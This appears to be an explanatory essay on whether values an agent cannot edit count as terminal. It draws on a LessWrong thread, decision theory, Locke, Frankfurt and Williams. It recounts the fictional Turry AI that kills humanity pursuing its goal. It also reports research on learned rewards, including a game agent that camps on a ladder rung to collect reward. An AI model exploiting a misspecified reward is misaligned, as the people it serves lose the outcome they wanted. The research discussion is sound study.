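# Whether a value you cannot give up would still be terminal if you could edit your own mind

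## The argument and the meaning of "terminal value"

A terminal value, also called a final or intrinsic value, is something a person or other agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something the agent wants because it helps bring about something else, as most people want a train ticket. Both kinds can come and go over a lifetime, but nobody can yet delete a value from their own mind at will. If someone keeps a value only because they can't remove it, it isn't obvious that they want the thing for its own sake, and they might discover that they never did if they gained the ability to remove it.

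This form of the puzzle comes from a February 2015 comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and artificial intelligence.

### The exchange

The thread began with a popular article on the blog Wait But Why (2015), in which Tim Urban told the story of Turry, a machine that a small company builds to write marketing notes by hand. The engineers give it a single goal, which is to write and test as many notes as it can, as fast as it can, and keep improving. Turry makes itself far smarter than any human, kills everyone, and covers the Earth with stacks of paper that all carry the same friendly sentence. Urban wanted to explain why such a machine would not grow out of its goal. He wrote that its motivation is whatever its makers programmed, and he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final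 goal.

Adam Zerner linked to the article on LessWrong on 4 February 2015, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for the site. In the thread, *Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2*, a user called pinyaka said he could not see why Turry would keep writing notes. He liked mint chocolate ice cream, but if he could rebuild his own hardware, he would pursue the reward itself rather than eat as much ice cream as possible, because he knew that the enjoyment came from his reward circuit. He thought a cleverer machine ought to see the same thing about its notes. In any case, he would not leave his reward centre wired to eating, sex and the other basic functions that evolution had left him wanting.

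*All of pinyaka's Comments + Replies*, a page on LessWrong, contains his side of the discussion that followed, along with the replies. A user called Ishaan thought pinyaka had picked his examples arbitrarily. Ishaan argued that evolution gave people their taste for food and sex, but also the things they value terminally and would not want to modify, presumably including morality. pinyaka answered that he didn't really believe he had any other terminal values. Ishaan asked whether he didn't at least count morality, meaning the things he cared about regardless of his own state of mind. pinyaka said he didn't, because even a value he can't give up right now "wouldn't necessarily be terminal" if he could directly modify the components of his mind. Such values are unalterable, he said, because he can't get at the hardware, "not because I wouldn't alter them if I could". He added that he would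 also have to see a reason to alter them.

Another user, Lumifer, argued that this implied someone with no terminal moral values would do anything for enough stimulation of his pleasure centre, including running a machine that mulches babies. pinyaka partly accepted this. He said that with the right conditioning he might build such a machine, or a doomsday device, since other people had done comparable things and he saw no reason to think himself so different. But Lumifer meant that if pinyaka really had no terminal moral values, he would take the deal now, without any conditioning. Lumifer didn't believe he would, arguing that some moral values are biologically hardwired into humans.

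Pinyaka conceded that he wouldn't build the machine in his present condition. He thought this didn't show what he would do if he could change his values, and he compared his restraint to not flying when he flaps his arms. Lumifer replied that pinyaka was confusing "terminal" with "immutable", and that terminal values can and do change. Lumifer also asked why pinyaka wouldn't build the machine as things stood, if doing so went against no terminal moral value, and how he defined the term.

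pinyaka defined a terminal value in the usual way, as something valuable in and of itself. He said that refraining from horrible acts didn't qualify, since it was only a way to avoid feeling horrible. He thought he had got the idea about inability from Lumifer, having taken "hardwired" to mean that people cannot do otherwise and that this inability is what makes the value terminal. Lumifer denied having said so. According to Lumifer, people are born with hardwired values and need extra effort to overcome them, but they do have a choice, and they regularly act against such values, in part because they have many values that tend not to be consistent. pinyaka asked how this related to AI, and that branch of the conversation ended. Later in the thread, he changed his mind about machines after a user called Gram_Stone sent him to a longer work on how to design an AI's goals, but he never said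 that he had changed his mind about himself.

### Ends, means and penicillin

Lumifer's question about the definition had a standard answer on the site. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) tried to clarify the distinction between the two kinds of value, which people handle well in practice. A man who wants chocolate puts his car keys in his pocket so that he can drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, he takes the keys out again. People confuse the two kinds of value in abstract discussion, because English uses the verb "want" for both. A brother whose sister is ill can say that he wants her to live and that he wants to give her penicillin, and the two wants sound like the same kind of thing.

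A brother wants to give his sister penicillin only because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he believed the injection would melt her into a puddle, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. That makes the penicillin an instrumental value. His wish that she live doesn't depend on any such prediction, so Yudkowsky's first attempt at a definition calls a value terminal when the agent's desire for it doesn't depend on its further consequences.

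He immediately pointed out that this is too simple. Suppose that saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The brother would cry and withhold the penicillin. By the first definition, his wish to save her then looks instrumental because it depends on the consequences, as though he had wanted her alive only because he believed that no black hole would follow. That description goes against common sense, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with it using the English definition.

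So Yudkowsky dropped English for a small mathematical model of a decision. The model has a list of possible outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies), a list of possible actions (give penicillin, don't), and two functions. The utility function attaches a number to each outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers: here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. The second function gives, for each action, the probability of each outcome. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action *a* is then the sum, over every outcome *o*, of the outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

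$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Giving penicillin comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it comes to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The agent picks the action with the higher total, so it gives the injection.

Terminal values are part of the utility function, *U*. Utility applies to outcomes and expected utility applies to actions, so they are different quantities even though both are numbers. To show what goes wrong when people confuse them, Yudkowsky described a philosopher who thinks that everybody is selfish. The philosopher maintains that a mother helps her son only for the happiness she gets from believing that he is well. When somebody objects that she might die pushing him out of the way of a truck, the philosopher replies that she would do it for the importance she attached to that decision. His first claim is about which outcomes the mother prefers, but his reply is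 about how highly she rates an action. Every agent in the model rates its chosen action highest, whatever it cares about, so the reply can't support the first claim.

Instrumental values have no place in this bare model, because actions lead directly to outcomes. They return once the model includes chains of causes. If reaching some state B usually leads to C, and the agent wants C, it can save effort by planning to reach B first, which gives B instrumental value. Yudkowsky treated this value as only a convenience for planning. A sensible agent stops caring about B where B stops leading to C. For example, getting into the car is a step towards the chocolate, but not if the agent gets in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

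Once the model includes causes, the black hole is no longer a problem. The outcome of saving the sister is now "the sister recovers and the Earth is destroyed", and its utility has more than one term. If, to use invented figures, her survival adds 1 and the Earth's destruction subtracts 1,000, then saving her scores −999 and letting her die scores 0, so the brother lets her die. Her survival still adds 1 and has not become a means to some other end. In every case where the Earth is safe, that 1 determines what he does. A value can therefore remain terminal even when another value outweighs it and the agent acts against it. Lumifer relied on a similar point in saying that people regularly act against their hardwired terminal values.

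Instrumental values also change with beliefs in a way that terminal ones don't. If the brother became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would no longer want to inject it, but what he ultimately cared about would stay the same. This suggests that we can tell the two apart by changing the belief about what a thing leads to and seeing whether the want goes too. Yudkowsky recommended dilemmas of roughly that kind, asking "Would you do X if Y?", though he warned that people can easily mislead themselves with them. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to human life and happiness. Yudkowsky didn't think that people can simply see their own values directly, and he called finding them "cognitive archaeology".

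None of this involves any power to change the utility function. In the penicillin model, *U* is given, and neither of the two actions would alter *U*. The model leaves out whether the brother could stop caring about his sister, by effort or by surgery.

Other definitions on the site also leave it out. JoshuaFox's LessWrong wiki entry, *Terminal Value*, defines a terminal value as an ultimate goal, an end in itself, and describes humans' terminal values as often contradictory and changeable. It also gives an example of an instrumental value becoming terminal, in which people who are at first kind for the sake of their reputation come to value kindness in its own right. In the thread itself, a commenter whose name has since disappeared gave a structural definition for machines that store their goals explicitly, which is a clearer test than any available for people. A goal is instrumental if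 its definition refers to a further goal, and terminal if it doesn't.

Both of these sources doubt that the concept fits humans very well. JoshuaFox says it is not known whether people have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, and the unnamed commenter would have been very surprised to find anything like a real terminal goal in a human. If people have no terminal values, then nothing pinyaka wants is terminal, including his moral values, whether or not he can edit his mind. His argument is interesting only if people do want some things for their own sake.

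### The argument in premises

pinyaka wrote his argument in three sentences and didn't lay it out in steps. Spelled out, and made as strong as the text allows, it runs like this:

1. The value stays in place only because the agent lacks the power to edit its own mind.
2. Given that power, and a reason to use it, the agent might remove the value.
3. A terminal value is one that the agent would keep even if it could remove it.
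4. So the value is not terminal.

The first two premises are close to his own words. He never stated the third, which we can call the editing test, but the argument needs it. The first two premises concern what would happen to the value, while the conclusion concerns what kind of value it is, and the third connects them. The nearest thing to it in the thread came from the other side, when Ishaan spoke of the things a person terminally values "and would not desire to self modify", as if the two naturally went together. pinyaka's own definition, which he gave only after Lumifer pressed him, was the ordinary one about being valuable in and of itself, and it doesn't mention editing.

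There is also a small slip between "might" and "would". If a terminal value is one the agent would keep, then a value the agent *would* remove isn't terminal, but a value the agent only *might* remove may or may not be terminal. pinyaka wrote "wouldn't necessarily be terminal", which strictly means only that you can't infer that a value is terminal from the fact that you are stuck with it. But he had also said that he didn't consider morality a terminal value, and he offered the remark about editing in support of that. That conclusion requires the stronger second premise, that he would remove the value if he had the power and saw a reason.

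He doesn't specify that reason in his parenthesis. He might remove his aversion to killing because it got in the way of something he wanted more. Or he might consider the aversion by itself and remove it because he had no use for it. The first case has something in common with the brother and the black hole, where one value loses to another. The second seems more like finding out that he had never cared about avoiding killing.

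His phrase "wouldn't be terminal if I had the ability" is also ambiguous. Read literally, it could mean that gaining the ability would change the value's status, so that the value is terminal now, while he is stuck with it, but would stop being terminal once he could edit it. Or it could mean that the value was never terminal and the ability would only reveal this. The second reading fits better with what he wrote next, that he can't alter these values because he lacks access to them, not because he is unwilling. He took himself to be willing already. On this reading, imagining the ability is only a way to find out whether the value is terminal now.

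In a later comment, arguing with Gram_Stone about machines, pinyaka doubted that an agent could care about something in and of itself unless there was some part of itself it couldn't modify. Taken with the argument above, his position is that being unable to change a value isn't enough to make it terminal, but that an agent that could change every part of itself might have no terminal values, or none except its own reward. Most of the thread's discussion of reward is about the second claim.

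### Wanting, being stuck with, and approving

The dispute mixes three properties that a value can have, and a value can have any one of them without the others.

An agent may want the thing for its own sake, not because of something further. This is what "terminal" means in Yudkowsky's essay, the wiki entry and pinyaka's own definition.

A value is immutable if the agent has no means of changing it, whatever the agent thinks of it. Immutability therefore depends on the agent's powers and tools. A simple chess program that picks its moves by counting pieces three turns ahead can't rewrite that rule, but the pieces matter only as a means to winning, so the rule is both immutable and instrumental. (JoshuaFox gives the chess program as an example, for a different purpose.) A terminal value can also change, as when a teenager loves a band for no further reason and is bored with it at thirty.

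An agent may also endorse a value, meaning that on reflection it wants to have that value. An agent can endorse a value it holds only as a means. For example, a student who studies only to get a job may be very glad that he cares about his grades. It is also possible to hold a value as an end without endorsing it. Someone with an old grudge may want his enemy to suffer, even though he would gain nothing from it, and strongly wish he didn't want this.

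Pinyaka's original comment involves all three. A value he "can't give up right now" is immutable, and "not because I wouldn't alter them if I could" means that he doesn't endorse it, or at least that his endorsement is not what keeps it there. He concluded that a value can be immutable without being terminal, so Lumifer's charge that he had confused "terminal" with "immutable" fits the comment less well than it first appears to. Lumifer agreed with that conclusion, and said so with some heat when pinyaka attributed the opposite view to him. Both men rejected the idea that being stuck with a value makes it terminal, but each suspected the other of holding it.

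They did disagree about endorsement, though neither used the word. Pinyaka thought that being willing to remove his aversion to killing, given the tools and a reason, counted against his valuing it in itself. Lumifer considered what pinyaka would refuse to do at the time, with the brain he had.

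## What being unable to change a value shows about wanting it

The first premise of pinyaka's argument is that a value stays in place only because the agent can't edit its own mind. He defended it by arguing that his refusal to build the baby-mulching machine was no evidence of what he valued. One might as well conclude, he wrote, that "I terminally value not flying when I flap my arms". By the same reasoning, people would terminally value whatever they are doing at any moment, since the laws of physics leave them no choice.

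The comparison shows that being unable to do otherwise isn't enough to make a value terminal. If it were, staying on the ground would be one of pinyaka's terminal values, because he can't do otherwise. It plainly isn't, and he may be flapping because he would love to fly.

That much is right, but it leaves open whether his aversion to killing is terminal for some other reason. The brother in Yudkowsky's penicillin example can't delete his concern for his sister either, and that concern is about as clear a case of a terminal value as anyone has offered. His inability to delete it neither makes it terminal nor prevents it from being so.

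The comparison also runs together two things that pinyaka might be unable to do. When he flaps his arms, gravity keeps him down, whatever he wants. Nothing of the kind keeps him from building the machine. He has hands and could buy the parts, and if Lumifer made him the offer he could say yes. He would say no because of an aversion he has, and the aversion is what he can't get rid of. His refusal is therefore a real choice, and only his continuing to have the aversion resembles his failure to fly. (What he lacks is a tool, unlike a mother who can't bring herself to abandon her child because she loves him.)

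### A menu with one item

Economists have a precise way of describing what a choice can show. A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what somebody chose when an alternative was available. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its entry on preferences, an option *X* counts as at least as good as *Y* for an agent if the agent chooses *X* from some menu that also contains *Y*. Writing *B* for the menu and *C*(*B*) for whatever the agent chooses from it:

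$$X \succcurlyeq Y \iff \text{for some } B,\; X \in C(B) \text{ and } Y \in B$$

The condition that matters here is the last one, that *Y* was on the menu. Let *k* be keeping the aversion to killing and *r* be removing it. At present the menu is {*k*}. By definition an agent has to choose something from any menu that isn't empty, and has to choose it from that menu, so the choice from {*k*} can only be *k*. All this reveals is that keeping the aversion is at least as good as keeping the aversion. Every possible ranking of the two options fits:

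| How the agent ranks the options | Choice when only "keep" is available | Choice when both are available |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers keeping | Keep | Keep |
| Prefers removing | Keep | Remove |
| Indifferent | Keep | Either |

Every row has the same entry in the middle column, so observing that a person still has a value doesn't tell us which row they are in. Lumifer's offer is different because it lets pinyaka choose between building the machine for a reward and refusing. If he refuses, he reveals that he prefers refusing, but not whether he would like to go on being someone who refuses.

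Whether he has any preference between *k* and *r* before he can choose between them depends on what a preference is, which economists and philosophers dispute. Some economists are behaviourists, who treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in what people choose. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions. One of their arguments, according to the encyclopedia entry, is that people seem to have preferences over things they can't choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another, or how Paradise is arranged.

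The mentalist view suits pinyaka better, because his claim that he is already willing makes sense only if a preference can exist before he has any chance to act on it. The evidence for the preference is then his own report. That report counts for something, since asking people is the usual way to learn about preferences they can't act on, but it is about a choice he has never faced.

Even when both options are available, a person's choice might not show what they prefer. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that choices and preferences can differ. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If each follows a rule against informing on a partner, an observer who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that each prefers to stay silent.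 In fact each would prefer to confess, but because both act as if they had other preferences, they end up better off by their real preferences than if both had confessed.

The editing test has the same problem. A man who could delete his aversion to killing might keep it because he had promised his wife never to edit his mind, and the aversion would still count as terminal under the test.

The offer can also change how you rank the options you already had. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a visitor would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home. On the next visit the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor hurries home, although he could still stay for tea, because he has learned something about his friend. You also learn something about a person who offers to delete your aversion to killing, and your answer may have more to do with that person than with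 how much you value the aversion.

### The locked room

*Locke On Freedom*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts a related case from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see and talk to, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company, and stays willingly. Locke thought it obvious that the man stays voluntarily but isn't free. For Locke, freedom requires both the power to do something if you will to do it and the power to refrain if you will to refrain. The man has only the first power, because the door is locked.

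A second man is in an identical locked room with someone he can't stand. He knows about the lock, so he doesn't try the door. The two cases look the same from the corridor, but the second man stays only because of the lock, while the first stays because he wants to, though his door is also locked.

pinyaka's first premise needs his values to be like the second man, and the word "only" carries all the weight. He was right that his values are unalterable because he can't get at the hardware. But that is just as true of any value he would fight to keep. To say that a value stays *only* because of the missing tool is to say that it would go if he had the tool, and that is the stronger form of his second premise over again. So the inability contributes almost nothing to the argument. What matters is the claim that he would make the change, and that claim rests on his own prediction.

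Some readers of Locke doubt that the happy prisoner stays even partly because he wants to, since he would have stayed anyway. The encyclopedia entry answers that an event can have two genuine causes, each sufficient on its own. The same answer works for values. A person's aversion to killing might persist both because nobody can remove it and because he would refuse to let anyone try.

A harder objection concerns what the prisoner knows. Locke also said that a paralysed man sits still voluntarily if he prefers sitting still to moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* report the Locke scholar Matthew Stuart's worry that someone who knows he can't move can't willingly refrain from moving. Locke's later account of the will seems to support Stuart. From the second edition of the *Essay* on, Locke held that people can will only what they take to be in their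 power. In an example close to pinyaka's, he wrote that a man might prefer flying to walking, but "who can say he ever wills it?"

If that is right, then pinyaka, who knows that he can't edit his brain, can't strictly will to keep or drop his aversion to killing. He can only prefer one or the other. Still having a value doesn't show whether he treasures it or is sick of it, just as not flying doesn't show whether someone longs to fly or is terrified of heights. So pinyaka can't infer from the constraint that he would shed his moral values if it were lifted, and the other side of the thread can't cite the fact that he still has them after all these years as evidence that they are terminal.

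A man locked in a room he wants to leave might rattle the handle or ask a passing guard for the key. Similarly, a person who wants to be rid of a value might try the crude methods that already exist, such as spending time with different people or practising the thing they shrink from. Such efforts are some evidence that the person wants to lose the value, but someone who makes none may also want to lose it and just think that trying won't work.

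### Wants that the constraint produces

In Locke's story, the prisoner longed to see his friend before anyone locked the door, so his wish has nothing to do with the lock. Often, though, a constraint does affect what someone wants. In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares that they are too green. Jon Elster drew on this fable in *Sour Grapes* (2016; first published 1983), which asks why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people tend to trim their wants to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour because he is convinced that he won't get them, yet on a simple utilitarian view he loses nothing when someone keeps him from them, since he thinks they're sour anyway. Elster called this process adaptive preference formation. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he took it to happen unconsciously,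 as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one can't have.

A constraint on editing one's mind could work in the same way. Someone who cannot get rid of his conscience might come to admire having one. The first premise would be partly true of him, since without the constraint he might never have come to approve of his conscience.

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, found an effect of this kind among 64 Harvard undergraduates they recruited for a photography course. Each student photographed things that mattered to them at the university, printed two of the pictures, and had to give one away. The experimenter told some students they could swap the prints within the next few days, and told the others their choice was final. The students who could still swap liked the print they had kept less than those who couldn't. Other students, asked to predict their feelings,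 expected the chance to swap to make no difference. In another experiment, with art posters, most people wanted the chance to change their minds, even though it made it harder for them to come to like what they had chosen.

This evidence is only suggestive, because liking a photograph is very different from refusing to kill. Still, it raises two difficulties for pinyaka. First, he was predicting how he would treat his values once he could change them, and the students in the experiment got a similar prediction wrong about a photograph. Second, if being able to undo a choice weakens people's attachment to it, then being able to edit a value might weaken the value before the person decides anything. The editing test would then measure partly what the person had valued and partly the effect of the test.

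A value produced by a constraint can be just as terminal as any other, because wanting something for its own sake depends on what the want is directed at, whatever caused it. A prisoner might learn chess because there is nothing else to do, and after ten years love the game for itself. Imprisonment explains why he loves chess, but he doesn't love it as a means to anything in the prison or to getting out. If an unchosen origin disqualified a value, hardly any values would be terminal, because nobody picks the upbringing or evolutionary history that gave them their first wants.

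The fox is a confusing example because he may not have changed what he values. He still wants sweet food, but he has talked himself into a false belief about where to find it. He wanted the grapes as a means to that end and stopped wanting them when his belief changed, just as the brother would stop wanting to inject penicillin if his belief about it changed. A fox who stopped caring about sweetness would have changed an end, and he could do that without being mistaken about the grapes.

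Adaptation casts more doubt on a person's endorsement of a value. If someone says that he is glad to have his conscience and would never remove it, he may have come to like it because he can't escape it, much as Aesop's fox came to scorn the grapes because he couldn't reach them. So we can't take his gladness at face value as evidence of what he would do if he could remove his conscience. But it may also be sincere and last even if he gained that ability. How the attitude arose doesn't settle whether it would last.

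### When the choice is free

An agent that cannot give up a value never gets to choose whether to keep it, so its choices cannot show whether it would. Even if an observer could add that option and watch the agent choose freely among as many others as she liked, she would learn what the agent prefers but might still not learn which of those things it wants for their own sake. Recent work on training AI systems shows how badly this inference can go wrong.

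*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts with the example of a woman called Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes from her choices. Alice is offered ice cream or vegetables and takes the vegetables. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

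Many AI systems learn from choices like Alice's through reward learning. In reward learning, a program estimates a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is in itself. The true function, *r*, represents the person's terminal goals. The paper uses a second function, *V*, for a situation's prospects, meaning the total reward the person can expect from then on, relative to the long-run average, if everything goes as well as possible. A plate of vegetables might have a low *r* and a high *V*.

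In a common method, described by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, people see pairs of short clips of behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The method assumes that they compare the rewards inside each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues model this with a rule from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), in which people add the rewards within a clip to those they expect from its final situation onward.

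The error follows from comparing the two assumptions. Take two one-step clips that begin in the same situation, one ending in *s* and the other in *s′*. Whatever they share cancels out, so the person's choice depends on *V*(*s*) − *V*(*s′*). The program attributes the same choice to a difference in reward, $\hat r(s) - \hat r(s')$, where $\hat r$ is its estimate. With unlimited data of this kind, and enough comparisons to link every situation to every other, the two differences must match, and so

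$$\hat r(s) = V(s) + \text{constant}$$

The program has learned the person's prospects and recorded them as the person's ends. With longer clips, the estimate becomes a mix of *r* and *V*.

Marklund and colleagues prove that giving an agent credit for useful steps can be disastrous, even though it might seem harmless because it should encourage the agent to take them. Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and the agent usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches the instrumental goal, an unpleasant step with a reward of −1, where it may stay or move on. Moving on leads to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward *M* and then returns the agent to the common state.

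As an illustration, suppose *M* is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a step. Suppose also that the learned reward function is correct except that it credits the unpleasant step with 5, a twentieth of the real prize. Under that function, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 a step, while staying at the unpleasant step earns 5 a step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there forever, and its true score is −1 a step, the worst possible in this example.

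The general result covers any learned function that mixes the two quantities, so that, apart from its scale and starting point,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

As long as the share β stays above some fixed minimum, however small, a large enough prize and a long enough wait will produce the worst possible outcome. This happens because the agent in the example can't return to the real goal often and can linger at a step that has good prospects but a poor reward.

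Marklund and colleagues point out that they have proved this only for their three-situation example, and that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to fit the neat formula. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from people. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward. People had wanted the ladder as a way to the key, but the agent's reward function gives reward for the rung itself. This makes the rung a terminal goal for the agent, however that reward came about.

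Even when nothing constrains the chooser, then, it may be impossible to tell means from ends by choices alone. In Alice's case, offering her ice cream as healthy as vegetables would help separate them. If she switches, she was eating vegetables for her health. She doesn't need to be able to edit her tastes for this test, only to have a way to get the same health benefit without the vegetables.

pinyaka could face an offer like that too. He said that he avoids horrible acts only to avoid feeling horrible, so imagine that he could build the machine and be certain of forgetting it at once, with his aversion to killing left exactly as it is. If he still refused, that would be evidence that the feeling wasn't all he cared about.

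## Values a person cannot bring themselves to give up

Suppose someone gives a mother a switch that would immediately, permanently and painlessly end her love for her young son, leaving the rest of her mind unchanged. Suppose too that a relative who adores the boy would raise him, so he would be no worse off. Until now she had no reliable way to stop loving him, and now she only has to flip the switch. Most people would still expect her to give it back, and she might explain that she just couldn't do it.

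Pinyaka can't change his values because he lacks the means, whereas the mother has the means but can't bring herself to use them. The power to edit your own mind removes only his kind of inability, since you still have to be willing to use it. Pinyaka assumed he would be, given a reason. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Bernard Williams thought that inabilities like the mother's make up much of who a person is.

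### Caring and love

In a pair of 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt distinguished caring about something from merely wanting it. A person with nothing to do might feel like flicking a crumb off the table, but would not mind if the urge vanished. When people care about something, they also "want to go on wanting it", at least until they have got it. They feel they have slipped if they neglect the desire, and they try to revive it if it fades. If people could switch off their desires, they would lose nothing by removing the urge to flick the crumb, but they would have a reason to keep their desire for something they cared about.

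People don't choose everything they care about. A mother can decide to stop buying a newspaper, but she can't decide to stop loving her son. She could perhaps arrange her life to make that love less likely to last, though Frankfurt thought that sometimes even this has no effect. He used "love" to mean an involuntary concern for the good of a particular person or thing, for its own sake, where no substitute will do. Love in this sense needn't rest on reasons, such as a parent noticing that a child is exceptional. Children usually seem valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love makes a child's hunger a reason to cook.

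Frankfurt also thought that love supplies people's final ends, or terminal values. Someone who wanted everything only as a means to something else would be busy all his life without achieving anything he wanted for its own sake. So the ends Frankfurt had in mind are both terminal and beyond the person's power to choose, though neither feature follows from the other.

The inability extends to actions. David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agreed that the preference involves no mistake in logic, but said that anyone who had it would be crazy. A sane person couldn't bring himself to make that choice, and if he even had to weigh it up, something would already be wrong with him. Frankfurt called such choices unthinkable. Someone can have the strength and skill to carry one out and still be unable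 to bring himself to do it. He may even conclude that he ought to do it and then find that he can't.

### Why the necessity isn't an obstacle

An addict who hates his addiction also can't help what he does, but few people would say that his craving gives him his deepest reasons. Frankfurt answered that the craving forces the addict to act against his will, while the mother fully endorses her love. She may be unable to resist it, but the constraint comes from her own will.

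Zimmerman (1995), in *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, doubts that welcoming an irresistible impulse makes a person free. He imagines a compassionate woman, Connie, who sees a bleeding child in the street and finds it unthinkable to walk past. An extreme agoraphobe finds it just as impossible to leave his house. Connie welcomes her impulse and he doesn't, but that doesn't make hers any easier to resist. The best reply Zimmerman can find is that Connie would have helped even if she could have resisted, so she acted because of her desire, not because it was irresistible. He isn't sure this makes sense, since a desire's strength seems to be part of how it explains an action. Still, the reply has the same form as the defence of Locke's happy prisoner, who would have stayed in the room even with the door unlocked. It is also enough for the question about values, because Connie helps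 the child for the child's sake whether or not she acts freely.

Frankfurt had a further reason for thinking of the necessity as a source of reasons. Something is important to you only if it makes an important difference, since many differences are trivial. But then you must already know which differences are important, which raises the same question again. He thought the only way to stop this regress is to appeal to the plain fact of what you do care about. Someone who set aside all his concerns to work out neutrally what he ought to care about would have nothing to work from. In Frankfurt's view, the mother's love is one of the things she reasons from, and it is solid enough for that because it is outside her control.

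### Whether she presses

Frankfurt came close to discussing the switch. He said that there may be steps that would make a person's love fade, but that someone who loves wholeheartedly cannot bring himself to take them. So he would predict that the mother won't press it. If she could press it without reluctance, he would say either that something had already undermined her love or that it had never been wholehearted.

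No mother could prove this prediction wrong, because it follows from Frankfurt's definition of loving wholeheartedly, which is to have nothing in you that would move you to stop. He chose this definition to keep the discussion simple, and he admitted that real people are so ambivalent that often we can say only that part of them loves something and part of them doesn't.

The mother might press easily for any of three reasons, and we can't tell which by watching her. Her love might already have run out, in which case she is removing very little. She might partly love her son and partly resent him, so that she still wants him to flourish for his own sake but also wants her freedom. Or she might only ever have wanted him to do well because of what it brought her, which is the case pinyaka's argument requires.

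The case is harder if pressing the switch would end her love but guarantee her son the best life possible. On Frankfurt's account, her love makes anything that would benefit her son a powerful reason for her, and this would benefit him enormously. But the account also implies that a wholehearted lover has no interest in ending her love, and here she has such an interest because she loves him.

Steinberg, in *Integrity as Incentive-Insensitivity*, discusses a version of this offer in which God makes the promise. He argues that someone truly committed to something won't reconsider the commitment for a reward, so the mother would refuse a million pounds. But she can be committed to her son without being committed to staying committed to him. If she kept her love at his expense, Steinberg thinks, she would be making a fetish of it. This seems right, so Frankfurt's "want to go on wanting it" needs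 an exception for cases where the wanting gets in the way of what is wanted. A mother who pressed the switch for her son would be acting out of love. The editing test would still count her love as not terminal, because she could have kept it and gave it up, even though she did so for his good.

### Luther's "I can do no other"

In 1521 the Diet of Worms, an assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, ordered Martin Luther to take back his writings against the Catholic Church. According to tradition he refused with the words "Here I stand. I can do no other," though he was capable of saying what the assembly wanted to hear.

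Williams called this kind of inability "moral incapacity". In *Moral incapacity* (2010; first published 1993), he used the term for incapacities that express a person's moral life, as when we praise someone by saying she isn't capable of a certain act. Being unable even to think of a course of action can be a virtue, but Williams pointed out that it can also be a kind of feebleness.

In a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013), Roman Altshuler distinguishes moral incapacity from merely psychological incapacity. Someone who is psychologically unable to do something, such as eat the brains of a living monkey, would fail if he tried, whereas someone with a moral incapacity won't try. If you know that you can't stomach something, you plan around it, as you would around a broken leg. But you usually find that you are morally incapable of something only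 at the end, after considering what to do. Williams thought that such a person discovers something about himself, so the result isn't up to him in the way that choosing a dessert is.

The chapter *Practical Necessity and the Constitution of Character* makes the same comparison as pinyaka. If a man can't fly by flapping his arms, that is a good reason to predict that he won't, and if he can't defraud his friend, people who know him well have almost as good a reason to predict that he won't. So pinyaka had a point, because both kinds of "can't" let others predict what a person will do, even though no outside force stops a person from building the baby-mulching machine.

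Altshuler also reports Williams's view that incentives do not overcome a moral incapacity, though a person may give way under torture. Lumifer's offer of unlimited pleasure for building the machine was such an incentive, and pinyaka conceded that he would turn it down.

Some philosophers doubt that Luther meant what he said literally. Zimmerman borrows an example from Peter van Inwagen and compares Luther to a loan officer who says he can't approve your loan. The officer could approve it, but only by breaking the bank's rules, which he isn't willing to do. Perhaps Luther could also have recanted and was just very unwilling. Ton van den Beld, whose argument Altshuler describes, points to the words that follow in the traditional version, "God help me", because a man who literally couldn't recant would not need help to stand firm.

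If the sceptics are right, the mother could press the switch but is extremely unwilling to. That would be a problem for Frankfurt's theory of necessity, but it wouldn't help pinyaka. His argument needs people who would edit out their values once they had the tools, and the mother wouldn't do that whether she is unable or only unwilling.

### More wiring

Pinyaka could reply that the mother's reluctance is another fact about her brain that someone with the right tools could edit. If she had one switch to turn off the reluctance and another to turn off the love, she could press the first and then feel no reluctance about pressing the second.

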